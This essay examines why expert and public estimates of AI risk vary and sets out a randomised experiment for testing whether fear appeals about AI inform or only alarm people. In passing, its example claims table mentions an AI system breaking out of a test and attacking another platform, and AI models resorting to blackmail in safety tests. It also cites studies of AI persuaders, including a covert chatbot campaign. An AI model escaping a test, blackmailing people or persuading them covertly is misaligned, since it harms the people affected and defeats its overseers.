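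The wording of a question can determine whether experts appear to have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared the answers of 49 researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecast for when machines would outperform people seemed to move from 2062 to 2076, but the change was statistically significant with one wording (p = 0.03) and not with the other (p = 0.86).

The public's answers can shift far more. The institute asked several hundred people online for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. After it showed them the odds of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. When it removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest odds that remained. By September 2024 the institute had not tried this on experts. Experts probably have firmer views, but specialists and officials can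 also use percentages loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

Newer surveys have not solved the problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one, and noted that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk. *Introducing LEAP* records a dispute over the institute's 2025 expert panel. The institute reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked experts what share of the panel would later choose that description. An expert could answer 23% and still be certain that most of the panel would not choose it. The institute corrected its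 wording after critics objected.

The 2026 panel's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. A message that convinced these experts that progress would be rapid could therefore raise their estimates a great deal without frightening them.

Experts may also disagree about what a probability means when they know little. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with one side that certainly has a star and three that might. Someone could answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. Two AI experts with the same knowledge might give different estimates of the risk for the same reason.

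### Who becomes an expert, and who pays them

Experts' estimates may be high or low because of who becomes an expert, rather than what experts know. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Like the AI safety leaders, some of these experts may have been worried before they joined the field. Selection can also lower estimates, because people who expect AI to kill everyone are less likely to choose a career building it. Kestin and Soares mention this as a possible bias in surveys of AI researchers.

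Both kinds of selection probably affected the tournament. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed out because they thought they had more urgent work to do.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the 2023 survey of AI researchers to effective altruism's focus on extinction. Only 15% of the invited researchers responded. But the invitations described the subject vaguely, which made it harder for researchers to take part because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues also looked for signs of self-selection bias and found none large enough to matter much.

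Social pressure can also push estimates in either direction. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds was whether their peers did. Following peers can be sensible, since a well-informed colleague's change of mind is evidence, but it can also keep a whole group in the same error. Among AI researchers, 55% thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher whose colleagues hold that view might hesitate to admit to a high estimate of the risk, whereas someone at a safety organisation might hesitate to admit to a low one.

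Money may also influence experts' estimates. Staff at AI companies could gain from playing down risks that invite regulation, and also from warnings that work as advertising. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously. For comparison, *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements varied with their employer, gender and worldview. But people who think chemicals are safe may also be more willing to work for a chemical company. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they take a job and again some years later.

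### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave AI specialists frightening, hopeful and neutral versions of the same evidence. The tournament and the collaboration tested the effect of argument, and the surveys tested the effect of wording that was not meant to frighten. None of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard talk raised their estimate, so specialists may be harder to sway than the public, but ten people are too few to show this.

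A randomised experiment would avoid most of the problems of selection, social pressure and money, because random assignment would spread experts of every kind evenly across the versions. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 reliably would take about 400 experts per version, or 1,200 for three versions. Grace and colleagues recruited more than twice that number by offering each person $50. At that rate, paying 1,200 experts would cost about $60,000.

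## Testing whether a message informs people or only alarms them

The randomised experiment proposed for AI specialists would also work on the public, who are easier to recruit. A campaign or research group that wants to know whether its message informs people or only alarms them could follow these steps:

1. Publish a plan that names the messages, the main comparison and the rules for excluding people, before anyone takes part.
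2. Recruit people through a general survey panel, without mentioning AI risk in the invitation. Ask what they already believe, and check that they are paying attention.
3. Randomly assign each person to one of six groups, five of which read a message about AI.
4. Straight afterwards, ask everyone for predictions about AI, ratings of true and false claims, and their feelings and policy views. Let them give part of their payment to charity.
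5. Ask again after ten days and after a month, with new questions.
6. Score the predictions once events have settled them, and tell participants which claims were false.

### Writing the messages

Four of the messages differ in whether they dwell on the danger or mention it briefly, and in whether they offer a remedy. A message that dwells on the danger and offers a remedy is an ordinary fear appeal. One that mentions the danger briefly and dwells on the good outcome the remedy makes possible is close to a hope appeal. The fifth group reads a facts-only message. The control group reads an unrelated text of the same length, so that reading it takes as much time and patience as reading the other messages.

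All five messages about AI should contain the same estimate of the danger, such as the invented panel's one in twenty. If only the frightening message contained it, its readers might worry more because of the number rather than the tone.

Each type of message needs several versions built on different stories, such as a power cut, a fraud and a failed safety test, because any one story may work unusually well or badly. Suppose the advantage of frightening versions over factual ones varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.1. An estimate of the average advantage from one story will typically be off by about 0.1, however many people take part. With ten stories, the typical error falls to 0.1 ÷ √10, or about 0.03.

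Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,000 American climate sceptics for *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*. Two thirds of them each read one of 60 real news articles about climate change, so each article had only about 11 readers. The rest read one of two articles on other subjects. Belief in climate change rose by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and this result can't depend on the peculiarities of one article. Sceptics in an earlier survey had predicted that such articles would backfire.

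The most important comparison is between the frightening message and the facts-only one. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, made a similar comparison with a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. Instructing the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them did not weaken its effect, but instructing it to persuade them without evidence did. If a facts-only message about AI changes people's minds as much as a frightening one, campaigns have little reason to use fear.

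### Questions that have right answers

For the predictions, participants give a probability for each of several dozen events that may happen within about six months, such as whether the FBI's next annual figure for losses from cyber-enabled crime will exceed $25 billion. The researchers can then calculate each person's Brier score. Some questions should be about good outcomes, or gloomy people will have an advantage whenever events go badly. The study needs many questions as well as many people, because everyone is predicting the same events. If one surprise changes the outcomes of half the questions, recruiting more people won't make the result more reliable.

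Ratings of claims give an answer the same day. Participants rate how believable each claim is from 1 to 7. Some claims should be true and others false, and each kind should include both alarming and reassuring ones:

| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| True | An AI system broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked another company's platform | The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% |
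| False | Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought extinction more likely than not | No AI model has ever resorted to blackmail in a safety test |

Researchers who study misinformation call the ability to tell such claims apart discernment, and usually measure it as

discernment = average rating of true claims − average rating of false claims

Suppose half of the true claims and half of the false ones are alarming, and the rest are reassuring. People rate every true claim 4 and every false one 3, so discernment, the difference between the two averages, is 1. A message that only alarms them raises their rating of each alarming claim by a point and lowers their rating of each reassuring one by a point. The true claims still average (5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4 and the false ones (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3, so discernment is still 1. But the average for alarming claims rises from 3.5 to 4.5, and the average for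 reassuring ones falls from 3.5 to 2.5. Researchers can therefore use the same ratings to measure changes in alarm and discernment separately.

Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, explain why researchers need to test people on both true and false claims. Someone who believes fewer false claims after a lesson may just believe less of everything. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-examined games that teach people to spot fake news, they found that the games led players to call more stories false, including true ones, without improving their discernment, the ability to tell true from false. Guay and colleagues recommend looking at discernment first and then at true and false claims separately, since a message can improve discernment by raising belief in true claims, lowering belief in false ones, or both.

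The average gap between ratings of true and false claims also grows when people simply use more of the scale. An alternative measure is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. The two measures can disagree. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five briefings. One described the persuasion techniques common in misinformation and reminded people that using such a technique doesn't make a claim false. People who read it favoured the true claim over the false one 80% of the time, against 76% for people without a briefing, but the increase in the average gap could easily have been due to chance. A team that chose between the measures after seeing its results could report either success or failure, so the published plan should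 name one. The briefing helped mainly with claims that people found unfamiliar, which is a reason to include claims that few participants will have heard.

### Feelings, trust and money

Participants should also rate how afraid and how hopeful they feel, how credible they found the message, and whether they think the remedy is achievable and would work. Without these ratings, researchers can't tell whether a message meant to frighten people failed to do so or frightened them without changing their beliefs. Tohidi and colleagues' articles raised concern about climate change without a detectable effect on emotions overall, so emotion probably did not cause the change.

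How credible people find a message is an imperfect measure of whether it informs them. Guo and colleagues found appeals to fear in 30% of 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, so experienced readers may treat frightening wording as a warning sign even when the message is true. People can also trust a false message. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed politics with human or AI persuaders. Whether they felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. Readers' reports that they learned something therefore don't show that a message informed them.

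A donation shows whether people will pay for what they say they support. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more, so even a small sum can reveal differences between messages. Tohidi and colleagues let people choose between a group that supported climate policies and one that opposed them, and their articles did not change donations overall. An experiment on messages about AI risk could likewise let people choose between a safety organisation and one that promotes faster development, so that people who become less worried can show it too.

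### How many people to recruit

To compare two groups of equal size, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists (80% power). For an effect of d = 0.29, the average for fear appeals, the formula gives 187 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people, so the formula gives 392 per group for d = 0.2 and 1,570 for d = 0.1.

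The difference between a frightening message and a facts-only one will probably be smaller than the difference between either and no message. If a facts-only message has half the effect of a fear appeal, the gap between them is 0.145, and detecting it takes about 747 people per group. Costello and colleagues likewise chose a sample large enough to detect whether a change to their chatbot had halved its effect.

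If one person in five ignores the text, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16, and the study needs 613 people per group instead of 392. Researchers should use only checks made before the message to exclude careless readers, because excluding people who skipped a frightening text would leave that group with unusually calm or interested readers.

Asking people's views before they see the message can save money because the study needs fewer participants. If the answers before and after have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 cuts 392 participants to about 200. According to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, researchers have often avoided this because they worry that the early questions will influence the later answers. Asking only a few general questions beforehand and keeping the detailed ones until afterwards would reduce that risk.

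Finding out whether a remedy changes the effect of fear takes far more people. The researchers must compare two differences:

(effect of more threat when there is a remedy) − (effect of more threat when there is none)

This calculation uses four group averages instead of two, which doubles the variance, so the number of people needed per group becomes 31.4 ÷ (difference)². Suppose more threat has an effect of 0.3 with a remedy and 0.1 without. Detecting the difference of 0.2 takes 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 12,560 in all. A smaller experiment can still estimate the average effect of more threat, because it can pool the groups with and without a remedy.

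Six groups of 392 make 2,352 people. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 to read three articles and answer questions, which took 38 minutes on average. At that rate, paying all the participants would cost about $39,000. A campaign with half the money should run only the control, facts-only and fear-with-remedy groups, which need 1,176 people, rather than all six groups with too few people in each.

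### Two possible results

Suppose the experiment included ten questions about whether particular things would go wrong with AI in the next six months, and three of those things did. The figures are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group gives the same answers. The gap is the difference between the two probabilities.

| Message | Probability given to the three events that happened | Probability given to the seven that did not | Gap in points | Brier score |
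|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 25% | 10 | 0.17 |
| Facts only | 45% | 25% | 20 | 0.13 |
| Fear with a remedy | 65% | 55% | 10 | 0.25 |
| Hope with a remedy | 25% | 15% | 10 | 0.18 |

The fear message raised every answer by 30 points, which moved the average from 28% to 58%. Its readers scored worst, no better than someone who says 50% to everything. The facts-only message raised the average by only three points, but its readers scored best because they became more worried about the right things. A researcher who measured only persuasion would call the fear message the best.

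The Brier score alone can still mislead, because a message that raises every probability can improve the score when most of the events happen. If the same groups had given the higher of their two probabilities to seven events that happened and the lower to three that did not, the fear group would have scored better than the facts-only group (0.18 against 0.23), although its gap would still have been only ten points. A research group should therefore report the gap as well as the score.

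In a different experiment, three of the ten events happen again, but fear makes people read more carefully, as affective intelligence theory predicts:

| Message | Probability given to the three events that happened | Probability given to the seven that did not | Gap in points | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 25% | 10 | 0.17 |
| Facts only | 45% | 25% | 20 | 0.13 |
| Fear with a remedy | 70% | 30% | 40 | 0.09 |
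| Hope with a remedy | 25% | 15% | 10 | 0.18 |

The frightening version again changed beliefs most, but nearly all of the change was in beliefs about events that happened. A campaign that got this result would have good reason to use that version, as long as it did not also raise belief in alarming false claims.

A non-significant difference between two messages' scores doesn't show that the messages are equally good. To show that, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used such tests on several messages, including one that relied on positive emotions, and found that any effect on belief in climate change was smaller than 0.2.

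### Mistakes that make a message look better than it is

Without a control group, a campaign can't tell whether a rise between two surveys came from its message, that week's news or a change in the questions. The rise may also come from regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a less extreme one next time. A campaign that recruits only people who put the risk below 1% will probably see their average estimate rise even if they read nothing. Costello and colleagues kept only people who believed a conspiracy theory, whose average belief would probably fall on its own, so they had 203 believers chat with the AI system about something else, such as cats and dogs. If the control group's answers move as well, the campaign should subtract that movement from the message's apparent effect.

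Starting beliefs make a self-selected audience easy to recognise. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the attendees Kestin and Soares surveyed already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. Agreement among the attendees could rise by at most seven points, and it rose by three. We can infer little from such an audience about how the talk would affect people who had not chosen to attend.

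Demand effects, in which people answer to please the researchers, can also produce a rise. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this with over 12,000 people by telling some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average this did not change the results, even when participants could earn money by confirming the hypothesis. One possible explanation, raised in *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), is that people who don't read carefully can't try to please the researchers. Their inattention would also hide the real effects of a message.

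de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately encouraged participants in 11 standard tasks to give the answers the researchers wanted, and used the results to put limits on the distortion. These averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A wish to please could therefore account for the whole of an effect of 0.1, but for less than half of an effect of 0.29. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from a review of the evidence that good design is usually enough to deal with the problem.

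One useful design compares a frightening text with a facts-only text. Readers of either can guess that the researchers expect more worry, so the guess should affect both groups. Ashkinaze and colleagues included a group that read an expert's story for this reason. If the frightening text raises stated concern but leaves donations, factual answers and discernment unchanged, its readers may only have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

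### Asking again later

Most message effects shrink quickly. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) divided the later effect by the initial one to measure how much remained. Across 18 experiments, an average of 44% remained after about ten days. For newspaper opinion articles, 52% remained after ten days and 50% after thirty, so most of the loss came in the first ten days.

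Less of the effect remains after longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their political conversations, the AI persuaders' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The fundraising conversations no longer had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers had a chatbot argue that social media was good for mental health whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations while it lasted and by 0.03 nine weeks after it stopped.

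Repeating a message makes its effect last longer for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports that, after a week, 32% of the effect of one climate message remained, compared with 83% of the effect of three messages. After eight weeks the advantage of repetition had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded.

Gains in accuracy can fade too. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) followed Americans through four surveys after they read articles about climate science. The articles made their beliefs more accurate, but only briefly, and sceptical opinion pieces almost eliminated the gain, as one of the researchers explained in GW Today's *Study*. However, *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* found that people still had more accurate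 beliefs than a comparison group 229 days after seeing one set of climate adverts. The adverts were not part of a fully randomised experiment, so the evidence is weaker.

A campaign that wants to detect a lasting effect needs a sample large enough for the smaller effect that remains later. If a message starts with an effect of 0.29 and 44% of it remains, the later effect is about 0.13, which takes 964 people per group to detect. The campaign would need to start with more, because some people won't return. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 84% came back after a week, and at that rate the campaign would need to start with about 1,150 per group. The study also checked that people in each group were equally likely to return. If frightened readers drop out more often than others, a message will look less frightening than it was.

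The second survey needs claims that participants haven't seen before. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in three countries in which an apparent lasting effect among Americans came from claims they had seen a week earlier. Every group did better on these repeated claims, whatever it had read or done in between.

How quickly an effect fades also suggests how the message worked. Coppock sorted the experiments by whether they gave people new information or mainly drew attention to things they already knew. After ten days, 58% of the effect remained in the experiments that gave new information and 18% in those that relied most on attention. Coppock admits that the sorting involved some judgement and that a few experiments could have been classified differently. Still, if a frightening message about AI has a larger effect than the facts-only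 version on the first day but not after a month, its advantage probably came from drawing attention to the danger, and its readers may have learned no more about AI than those who read only the facts.
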